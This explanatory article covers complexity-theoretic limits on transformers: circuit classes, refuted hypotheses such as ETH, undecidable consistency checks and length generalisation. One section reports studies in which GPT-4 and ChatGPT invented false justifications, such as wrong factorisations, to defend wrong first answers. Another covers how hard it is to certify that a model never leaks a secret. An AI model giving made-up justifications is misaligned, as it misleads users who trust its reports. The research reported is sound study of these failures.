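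The result also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that chain of thought makes transformers more powerful. A one-layer transformer can follow all L links if it writes an intermediate token for each, while an L-layer transformer without these tokens needs a size that grows as a power of n.

However, if H·d·p is 200,000, the theorem applies to a one-layer model only for texts of at least 10^85 tokens, and to a two-layer model only for texts of at least about 10^1,357 tokens. The theorem is evidence that extra layers matter in principle, but it can't explain mistakes in texts short enough for anyone to write.

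Chen and colleagues also explain why it is hard to prove as much about encoders, which are transformers without masking. A proof that an encoder with a fixed number of layers needs size at least n^ε for some task would yield a breakthrough about circuits with threshold gates. The conjecture about triples concerns encoders, so proving it faces this obstacle.

### What the assumptions about TC0 rule out

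For realistic models, the limits depend on whether TC0 equals one of the larger classes. The table shows which checks each equality would make possible. In the first four rows, each equality would also make the checks in the rows above possible.

| If this were true | These checks would become possible |
|---|---|
| TC0 = NC1 | One pass could check nested claims and the order of five cups after a series of swaps. |
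| TC0 = L | One pass could check claims that people arrived on the same day, with one claim that two arrived on different days. |
| TC0 = NL | One pass could check "older than" claims and if-then claims that link two facts. |
| TC0 = P | One pass could check claims about odd and even numbers and rules with several premises. |
| P = NP | A chain of thought of polynomial length could check any combination of "and", "or" and "not". |

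If TC0 equalled P, a single pass padded with filler tokens could solve every problem that a model can solve with a chain of thought of polynomially many tokens. The pass might still need a huge number of filler tokens, which let a transformer use the full power of TC0. P = NP alone would not help a single pass, which could check arbitrary combinations only if TC0 also equalled NP.

TC0 ≠ NC1 is the strongest of these assumptions. NC1 lies inside L, NL, P and NP, so proving that TC0 ≠ NC1 would show that TC0 is smaller than all of them and make every limit in the first four rows a theorem. Proving that P ≠ NP would not settle those rows.

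*TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, listed TC0 versus NC1 as unsolved on 10 August 2026. No proof either way was public as of 5 December, despite the many AI results that autumn.

Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are still very weak. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, prove that some problem needs about n^2.5 gates on two-level circuits. That problem is solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP, a class that seems much larger than NP. Nag (August 2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, proves a lower bound of nearly n³ on the number of wires, also for two levels. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that a much easier problem, one in NC1, has no threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*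 (2026) calls proving superpolynomial lower bounds for TC0 a central open problem, and notes that strong bounds aren't known even for three levels.

The natural-proofs barrier is one reason for the lack of progress. Most proofs that a class of circuits is weak also provide an efficient test that distinguishes the functions those circuits compute from random ones. But Moni Naor and Omer Reingold described functions that TC0 circuits can compute and that probably no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If no such test exists, no proof of this kind can show that TC0 is weak.

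A proof may be close in another respect. *TC0 wires* explains that it would be enough to show that, for one fixed ε > 0, evaluating nested claims takes at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that telling odd from even takes n^(1+c^(−d)) wires at depth d, with c about 2.41. The exponent is only about 1.00015 at depth 10, and it gets closer to 1 as the depth grows. A similar bound for nested claims would also be enough if it held for every c above 1.

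Whether L equals NL is also an open question, but it matters less for transformers because TC0 lies inside both. *Open problems in complexity theory* notes that the most memory-efficient general method for finding paths in directed graphs still dates from 1970. It uses memory proportional to (log n)², while finding paths in undirected graphs takes only memory proportional to log n.

### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

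Theorists often need to know how long a problem takes to solve, which can't be derived from P ≠ NP, so they adopted more specific conjectures about running times. AI systems refuted three of the best-known ones in October 2026.

The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers in a list of n that sum to zero takes about n² steps. The All-Pairs Shortest Paths hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, found faster algorithms for both problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives times of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the saving for 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers is less than 2%. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different randomised algorithm that also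 beats n^(2−ε) for some constant ε > 0, and extended the approach to any fixed odd number of summands.

One problem of this kind is finding three figures that sum to zero in a set of accounts. The 3SUM hypothesis implied that no model running in time n^(2−ε) could solve this problem at every length. The new algorithm does so, which shows that this conclusion is false.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of claims about n facts can all be true, where each claim offers up to three alternatives. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. For any fixed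 number k of alternatives per claim, its algorithm takes at most 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, the bound given earlier, and also counts the ways all the claims can be true. Both companies checked their results in Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation has since appeared.

Refuting ETH also refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), because SETH implies ETH. SETH held that as k grows, the time needed to solve k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to the 2^n of trying every combination.

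In practice, OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than trying every combination. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings from OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything else. The version with the best bound tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (facts and claims), while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a practical speedup from another method.

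The new bound also doesn't apply to all problems in NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that translating the travelling salesperson problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the algorithm to help. The best method for that problem still takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities.

These failures give little reason to doubt TC0 ≠ NC1, which has a kind of support that the refuted hypotheses lacked. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find a fast method for SAT, and such a method would put every problem in NP into P. Only the first kind of reason supported the refuted hypotheses. Both kinds support TC0 ≠ NC1, because a constant-depth circuit for the five cups would put every problem in NC1 into TC0. The October algorithms also change running-time exponents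 without moving any problem into a smaller class in the earlier ranking, and the limits on one pass depend on depth rather than on those exponents.

### Reasoning steps without the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH used to give a simple argument that checking arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not" takes exponentially many reasoning tokens. A computer can run a transformer that writes t tokens in time polynomial in t and the input length. If t grew more slowly than every exponential 2^(cn), this would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allowed.

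If the hypothesis is false, the conclusion is false too. A transformer can imitate any algorithm by writing about one token per step, so the faster algorithms that would then exist would allow chains of thought shorter than 2^(cn) tokens for every c > 0, once n is large enough. If P ≠ NP, the chains still have to grow faster than any polynomial. The gap between these limits is wide. For example, neither P ≠ NP nor any known algorithm settles whether 2^√n tokens would be enough.

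Models that search by making assumptions and taking them back provably need exponentially long chains of thought on some inputs. This follows from Haken's lower bound for resolution, which covers such searches and doesn't assume ETH. The new algorithms must therefore use steps that resolution can't simulate efficiently.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help a model with a realistic budget, because at every size that fits in a computer, imitating the algorithm would mean writing out an exhaustive search.

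### Can faster architectures find the most similar documents?

Attention compares every position with every other, so its running time on n positions grows as n². Mamba and other alternatives are faster. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argue that any such speedup makes some tasks impossible. They represent each of n documents by a list of ones and zeros that records which keywords it contains, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists. Assuming SETH, they prove that no algorithm can find the most similar or least similar pair in time n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, once the lists are long enough.

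SETH is false, so these theorems no longer support that conclusion. But nobody has found a fast algorithm for these tasks, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* points out that consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

The conclusion can rest on a weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Suppose each of n witnesses lists the days on which a meeting might have taken place. Two witnesses contradict each other if their lists have no day in common. Finding such a pair is the orthogonal vectors problem. This can be harder than detecting that the whole set of statements is contradictory, which only requires checking that no day is on every list.

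The conjecture, as stated in *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026), is that for every ε > 0 there is a c such that no algorithm solves the problem for lists of length c log n in time O(n^(2−ε)). SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture could still be true if SETH is false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list Orthogonal Vectors among the problems their method didn't speed up, and no refutation of the conjecture was public by 5 December 2026. Existing algorithms run faster than n² for each fixed c, but the saving shrinks towards zero as c grows.

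The limit on finding the least similar pair can rest directly on the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead of SETH. Two lists with nothing in common have a cosine of zero, the lowest possible, so an algorithm that finds the least similar pair also solves the orthogonal vectors problem.

The argument also works for finding the most similar pair with one document from each of two collections. We group the documents by how many keywords they contain, then swap ones and zeros throughout the second collection. Within any pair of groups, two documents that had no keyword in common now have the highest similarity possible. There are only about (log n)² pairs of groups, so checking them all adds little to the running time. The argument for a single collection is longer and needs longer keyword lists.

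Without any unproved assumption, Alman and Yu construct a single attention head that solves the orthogonal vectors problem, using vectors with one more entry than the keyword lists. A single head can also tell whether any two documents are more or less similar than a given threshold. A standard transformer can therefore do these tasks, but the claim that every faster architecture must fail at them depends on a conjecture.

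### Why VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If rows are guests, columns are rooms, and each entry is 1 if the guest would accept the room and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give every guest a separate room.

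Anthropic proved that a circuit made of additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in n.

Such a circuit has to produce the right polynomial, a formula that is correct for all numbers, while a Boolean circuit has to be right only when the inputs are zeros and ones. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they are equal when x is 0 or 1. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) treats formal polynomials and Boolean functions as different targets. A Boolean circuit might use a shortcut that works for zeros and ones but not for other numbers.

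Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives an example of how far the Boolean and algebraic settings can differ. Deciding whether a two-level Boolean formula can ever be true is NP-complete, but there is a fast randomised method for the corresponding algebraic problem, deciding whether a circuit's polynomial is nonzero.

The direct Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that circuits of polynomial size and depth (log n)² can't count the solutions of NP problems. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even this counterpart, which is weaker than the claim that NP problems need circuits of more than polynomial size. The counterpart also wouldn't separate TC0 from NC1, because counting solutions is much harder than evaluating nested claims.

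*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* proves a new lower bound for Boolean circuits. To distinguish contradictory formulas from formulas that are true in exactly one way, a circuit needs at least about N(log N)^η gates, where N is the input length and η is some positive constant. This bound is only slightly more than linear, whereas proving P ≠ NP through circuit size would require a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

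In the same week, OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n higher than 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* says that the algebraic result gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation, and that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

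## What if the clashing claims are not yet written, or not in view?

The limits so far apply to claims already in the model's input. Other limits apply when the model is still writing or makes its claims in separate conversations. For several standard idealised transformers, no program can always tell from the weights whether two of the model's answers could ever clash.

### An early claim that leaves no consistent ending

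Suppose a model is writing a work rota for Monday to Thursday. Four people each work one day, no two of them on the same day, and the prompt sets these limits:

- Ana can work Monday or Tuesday.
- Ben can work Tuesday or Wednesday.
- Cy can work Wednesday or Thursday.
- Di can work only Thursday.

If the model begins with "Ana works on Tuesday", it breaks none of these limits. But Ben then has to take Wednesday and Cy Thursday, which leaves no day for Di. The text doesn't contain a contradiction yet, but any completion of it will contain one. With more people and more days, the clash can appear any number of sentences after the claim that caused it.

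Computers can plan rotas of this form efficiently, but some texts are much harder to plan. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies texts that state a logical formula and then list, one by one, the facts of a situation that makes it true. Checking a finished text is easy because it only requires evaluating the formula once, but choosing the first item on the list can be as hard as any problem in NP.

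To see why, take any set of claims S, and let the formula be "either the lamp is off, or every claim in S is true". The list starts with the lamp. "The lamp is off" always allows a consistent ending, because it makes the formula true whatever follows. "The lamp is on" allows one exactly when S is consistent. A model that gave "on" a probability above zero if and only if a consistent ending could follow would therefore decide, in a single token, whether S is consistent.

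Standard language models compute each token in polynomial time. Lin and colleagues prove that no such model can give positive probability to all the correct texts of this kind and to no others, unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP. This holds even with unlimited data and computation for training, and even if the model uses different weights for each text length, as long as the number of weights grows polynomially. The assumption that such circuits can't solve every NP problem is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists accept it.

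A model could stay consistent by always writing "the lamp is off", but it would then never produce the correct texts in which the lamp is on. If the formula is S alone, the model has no such safe choice. Even given that S is consistent, it still has to find a situation that fits S.

Softmax gives every token some positive probability, so a real model can't give contradictory texts zero probability. Lin and colleagues show that, for a distribution built from these texts, any such model also gives some contradictory text at least as much probability as some correct one.

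### Settling the facts before writing

Hidden text can remove this difficulty if the model writes it before the visible text. A novelist who draws up a family tree first can check each new sentence against it, and the finished novel will be consistent because all its claims describe the same family. Lin and colleagues prove that if a model starts with polynomially many hidden tokens, the visible texts it can produce may form any nonempty set in NP. Hidden text at the end adds nothing to what the model can produce, because the visible text is already fixed.

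This works when the model can choose its claims. If a user supplies them, the model has to find a situation that fits them, and a chain of thought of polynomial length can't always do that unless P = NP.

### Models that defended a wrong first word

A wrong first word can leave a model with no ending that is both true and consistent with what it has written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested how ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 behaved in this position. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

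- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator both represent a given state and attend a given college? The correct answer was always no.
- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can one fly from one particular city to another? The correct answer was always no.

ChatGPT's first token was "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4's was 96% of the time. ChatGPT got 40% of the answers right and GPT-4 only 17%. Both models always went on to justify their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745, which is 9,685. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it said no.

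When Zhang and colleagues showed the models their own false claims separately, ChatGPT classified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 classified 87% as false. The invented factors kept each answer consistent with its first word but contradicted the same model's other outputs. A few of GPT-4's answers instead included an admission of error partway through.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong first words to the limit on one pass, but their questions don't test that explanation well. A lookup table could hold every prime below 20,000, and the theorem doesn't apply to a fixed number of flights. Nobody has shown that testing for primes lies outside TC0, even under the usual assumptions. All the questions in each set also had the same correct answer, so a model that guessed yes and no equally often would have scored about 50%. GPT-4's 17% therefore mostly reflects which word it favoured. The finding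 that the models could recognise their own false claims doesn't depend on the explanation.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced errors to zero for senators, at most 10% for primes and at most 30% for flights. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

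### Errors that carry over in later models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first token. They can still carry an error from one step to the next. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) examines false answers to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's false answers and 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's, the model had repeated the same flawed claim while reasoning.

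In a smaller share, 1.0% and 4.6%, the final answer didn't match the reasoning. Another model's reasoning arrived at the musician Freddie Keppard, but its answer was "Fred Hager". Both names were in the context window, so this was the easiest kind of contradiction to check.

More reasoning doesn't always help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking reduced false answers in Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but increased them in some other models. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of an error at each step, and this bound rises as the chain gets longer.

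Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

In the same data, unsupported claims became less likely as the models grew, even though each one became a stronger sign that another would follow. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives a fall from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported claim.

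### Consistency over every possible prompt

Whether claims from separate conversations agree depends on the model's weights, so one could try to verify from the weights that no two prompts will ever produce clashing answers. This is at least as hard as satisfiability for transformers, the problem of deciding whether there is some text to which a given transformer T answers yes.

Deciding whether a transformer T outputs yes on any text reduces to deciding whether a transformer contradicts itself on any text. The reduction builds a slightly larger transformer that reads a text followed by one of two equivalent wordings of a question. The new model always outputs yes for the first wording. For the second, it outputs no if T would output yes on the text, and yes otherwise. It therefore contradicts itself on some text exactly when T outputs yes on some text.

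Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, prove that no program can solve the satisfiability problem for encoders with averaging hard attention. They use texts that list coloured tiles in rows of one, two, three and so on, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. A four-layer transformer can check such a text:

1. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile.
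2. In the next layer, each tile attends to the tiles before and after it and to its neighbour in the next row. For a tile in row i, counting from zero, that neighbour is i + 1 places further on.
3. The model accepts if every pair of neighbours obeys the rules and the first and last tiles are the required ones.

The rules can encode any computer program, with each row showing the program's memory at one moment. The transformer then accepts at least one text if and only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop. The result holds even if the transformer's numbers have only logarithmic precision.

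Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, extend this to softmax attention. Their transformers have just two attention layers, no masking and no positional information, so their output depends only on how often each token occurs. They can still test equations involving these counts. For example, a transformer can accept a text if the square of its number of "yes" tokens is one more than twice the square of its number of "no" tokens, as with three "yes" and two "no" tokens. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

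With a fixed number of bits per number, the problem can become decidable but remains extremely hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that for unique hard attention it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Some problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this hardness doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

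They also construct small transformers that accept only enormous texts. A transformer's size grows polynomially with a parameter N, but the shortest text it accepts has at least about 2^(2^(cN)) tokens for some constant c. If c were 1, N = 9 would already give about 10^154 tokens. No one could write a text that long, so testing would never find one that the transformer accepts, but one would also never occur in practice.

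The table also uses NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in exponential time.

| Transformer | Is there a text that makes it say yes? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hard attention, even at logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |
| Softmax, two attention layers, no positions or masking | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues (2025) |
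| Unique hard attention, fixed precision | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax or averaging hard attention, fixed precision, position vectors that repeat | Decidable, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |
| The same, but position vectors need not repeat | NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |

Some models can still be proved consistent despite these results. For example, a model that answers yes to everything never gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, and this can be obvious from its weights. But in the undecidable cases, no method gives the right verdict for every model.

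### Prompts of limited length

Real models have a maximum window, so one could in principle try every prompt, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) ask whether there is a faster way. They study leaks of secrets, but their results cover any unwanted output that an efficient test can recognise. The system under test can be any polynomial-time program, including one that runs a model on two prompts and compares the answers.

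If the output is deterministic, it is easy to check whether a given prompt is bad, but certifying that no bad prompt exists is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, some safe models have no short proof of safety. Certification takes polynomial time for some very simple transformers, in which a single attention head attends to the whole prompt after layers that each attend to only a short stretch of it. Adding a second layer that attends to the whole prompt makes the problem coNP-complete.

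Feng and Stiller also measured how much spot checks miss. They trained models on planted secrets and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of these cases on average. Contradictions that only a few prompts trigger would be just as easy to miss.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

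One could try to make a model consistent by translating equivalent questions into a standard wording before answering. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove that no program can correctly answer every wording of certain simple questions, even though some program can answer them all correctly when each has only one wording.

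In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to choose how long each treatment lasts so that the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment alone. In general, the patient should get only the faster treatment, but if the rates are equal, any split of the dose is correct.

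The difficulty is that the question may describe a rate by giving a computer program that produces better and better approximations of it. An AI can compare two such rates by running both programs until the approximations separate, but this never happens if the rates are equal.

Suppose a₂ is always 1/2. Then the rates are equal only in the problem where a₁ is also 1/2. If each problem has one fixed wording, an AI can always be right by storing the wording of this problem and using the comparison for all the others. But infinitely many programs describe the number 1/2, and no AI can recognise them all.

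A question can even exploit the AI's own code. Suppose the program that describes a₁ works like this:

1. It produces the approximation 1/2 again and again while it runs the AI on this very question.
2. When the AI answers, the program checks whether the answer gives more time to the first treatment than to the second.
3. If so, it makes a₁ slightly smaller than 1/2. If not, it makes a₁ slightly larger.

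The AI's answer is then wrong, because the correct answer uses only the faster treatment. The two rates are so close that the mistake would hardly change the treatment time, but no general method for answering correctly can exist.

The theorem assumes that the AI always answers and that it accepts questions of any length and numbers described by programs. Deployed chatbots can decline to answer, and their context windows are limited. The question that Bastounis and colleagues guarantee the AI will fail may be about as long as the AI's code, plus up to 3,300 characters if the code is in MATLAB. For a model with 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, the question could be about 6 gigabytes long, while a context window of 256,000 tokens holds roughly one megabyte of text.

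Bastounis and colleagues reply that much shorter failures usually exist, because the question only needs to contain the part of the code that handles arithmetic. It isn't clear that a neural network has a small, separable part that does this. They also show GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude getting short versions of the treatment question wrong. But a simple program could have answered those versions correctly, so the theorem doesn't explain the mistakes.

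The theorem also doesn't show that a model must contradict itself. Bastounis and colleagues use "consistent reasoning" to mean giving correct answers to all equivalent wordings of a question. A model that always recommended the first treatment would never contradict itself, even though it would often be wrong.

The paradox also applies to checkers. Every checker, even one that uses randomness, has at least one input on which its probability of judging the AI's answer correctly is no more than one half. It could still be right 95% of the time on the questions people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar distinction, as its title indicates, about proofs that every language model must give some false answers.

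Bastounis and colleagues show that an AI can avoid all these errors if it may say "I don't know". For the treatment question, it runs the two programs for a set number of minutes. If the approximations separate, it gives the answer with a proof, and otherwise it says it doesn't know. More time lets it answer more questions, though it never answers when the rates are equal. Every answer it gives is correct, so no two can contradict each other, even in separate conversations.

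## Do trained models learn the consistency checks that theory allows?

Training finds some of these checks, but often in a form that works only on inputs about as long as the training examples. The theorems so far describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each slightly reducing the model's errors on a batch of examples, so it is unlikely to find the right weights if no series of small improvements leads to them. Large language models also miss contradictions in controlled tests where theory gives no reason for them to fail.

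### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues studied this problem with the earlier puzzle, which asks whether 2n points form one ring or two rings of n. The puzzle can be written as a set of claims. Each link represents the claim that two people arrived on the same day, and a final claim says that Ana and Zoe, the two marked people, arrived on different days. The claims contradict each other if there is one ring and are consistent if there are two. In the earlier ranking, this puzzle falls under equalities with one inequality, which is complete for L.

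They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights on the puzzle, showing them only the correct verdicts. The number of training steps needed for 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each. Depth was probably not the obstacle, because Ana and Zoe are seven links apart when n = 7, and three rounds of the doubling method from the earlier sections cover eight links.

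The check is hard to learn because a model that has learned to combine fewer than n of the links still does no better than guessing. Small changes to its weights don't reduce its errors, so there is no signal to guide training.

Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task to measure this. It is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c) for some constant c.

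Here Y is the correct answer, X[S] is the tokens at the chosen positions, and P̂ is the histogram of the input, which is how often each token occurs. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The globality degree is the number of tokens a model must combine, in addition to using the token counts, before it has any useful information about the answer. For the ring puzzle, it is at least n.

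They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove that training fails on one variant of the puzzle, which has either one ring of 3n people or three rings of n. The proof assumes that the weights start out random and that future tokens are not masked. Experiments support the rest of the conjecture.

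If the conjecture is right, the tasks that are easy to learn are close to a class called NC0, in which each output depends on a fixed number of input bits. NC0 is even smaller than AC0, although the histogram allows the easy tasks to include some counting.

For the voters around a table, the histogram contains the number of "opposite" claims, which determines the answer. The globality degree is therefore as low as possible, and the barrier doesn't explain why trained transformers have trouble telling odd from even. The barrier does apply if only some of the claims count and the model has to discover which. If k of the n claims are relevant and k is at most n/2, the globality degree is k.

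A model can also score well without learning to follow chains. When Abbe and colleagues drew 24 links at random among 24 points, a transformer needed only about 2,000 training steps to judge whether two points were connected with an accuracy above 80%. Further tests suggested that it relied on shortcuts, such as how many links each point had. Ordinary text probably offers many such shortcuts.

### Which scratchpads help

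A scratchpad is the space where a model writes its intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues find that it helps only if training shows the model what to write there.

With an "agnostic" scratchpad, the model's intermediate text is unrestricted, and training scores only the final answer. The proof for the variant puzzle extends to this case, so this kind of scratchpad alone doesn't overcome the barrier. But the proof covers only models trained from random weights, whereas reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are pretrained on a great deal of text, including worked solutions, before they are trained on final answers.

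With an "educated" scratchpad, the model trains on examples of the right steps. For the ring puzzle, it names one person after another, starting with Ana, until it reaches Zoe or returns to Ana. Each name depends on only a few tokens, so the globality degree falls to 3, and transformers learned the task easily. But they also learned how long the path should be. In one experiment with 24 people, a model trained on paths of 6 steps reached perfect accuracy but then failed on paths of 12 steps, even though the text was not longer.

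An "inductive" scratchpad fixed this. It hides every earlier step except the latest, so the model has to learn one rule for getting from each step to the next. A model trained this way on 6 steps also handled 12. With similar scratchpads, models trained to tell whether the number of 1s in up to 30 bits is odd or even still worked at 50 to 55 bits, and models trained to add 10-digit numbers could add 18-digit ones. These scratchpads need a designer who already knows a step-by-step method, and the arithmetic versions also needed specially formatted inputs, such as random spaces between the digits.

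### Chains of thought longer than those in training

The failure at 12 steps is an example of poor length generalisation, where a model doesn't extend what it has learned to longer problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that under standard conditions, chains of thought guaranteed to extend to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC0. But with the best possible weights, polynomially long chains can solve every problem in P.

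Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language for counting the positions in a text that have some property and comparing the counts. Earlier research showed that if a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealised learner will also solve it on inputs longer than its training examples. This learner always finds weights that fit those examples perfectly, and it favours simple solutions. Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can write every token of a chain of thought, the problem that the chain solves is in TC0.

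On a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner therefore fails for infinitely many training lengths, provided the test length is chosen to suit each one. If TC0 ≠ NC1, tracking five cups is such a problem. The result assumes a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of representing positions. It doesn't show how far beyond the training length failure begins, so a model could still work at twice that length.

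The difficulty comes from two operations that don't extend reliably to longer texts: going to an arbitrary place in the text and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. The Turing-machine construction from the earlier section relies on both.

Kraus and colleagues replace each of them with a method that does extend. They put a unique label, called a signpost, next to each item, so the model can find the item by matching labels. They also have the model write down changes instead of current values. Suppose a text describes many lamps, all off at first, and the model writes "7: off to on" or "7: on to off" whenever lamp 7 changes. Lamp 7 is on exactly when its "off to on" entries outnumber its "on to off" entries. The model can check this by counting, without finding the latest entry.

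With both changes, a chain of thought that extends to any length can simulate any Turing machine, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time. However, longer problems need more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow. Kraus and colleagues point out that a real model has a maximum window of N tokens, so N/2 signposts are enough.

With the right format, a model can work out whether a string has an odd or even number of ones without signposts. Given the bits 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare the number of words it has written with the number of ones in the input.

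Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. When the task was to decide whether a count was odd or even, an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer inputs, while the new format still worked at length 60. With signposts, models could track five cups up to about 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still when they also recorded changes.

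The format also matters for models that people use in practice. When given worked examples with numbered signposts, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models were generally more accurate on the cup problem and on nested claims, especially for longer inputs.

### Training that does extend to longer inputs

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem with chain of thought. The problem is to track a state through a series of changes, as with the five cups. Kraus and colleagues explain that this result doesn't contradict their theorem, because Huang and colleagues give each step its own identifier and allow more identifiers for longer problems.

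How far the learned method extends depends on what the model tracks. Exactly one shuffle leads from any given order of the cups to any other, so a model that writes down the complete order can be trained on problems of a fixed short length and still solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the maximum the set-up allows. If the model tracks only the red cup, many different shuffles could have moved that cup from second place to fourth. Attention then spreads to shuffles other than the next one, and the method extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

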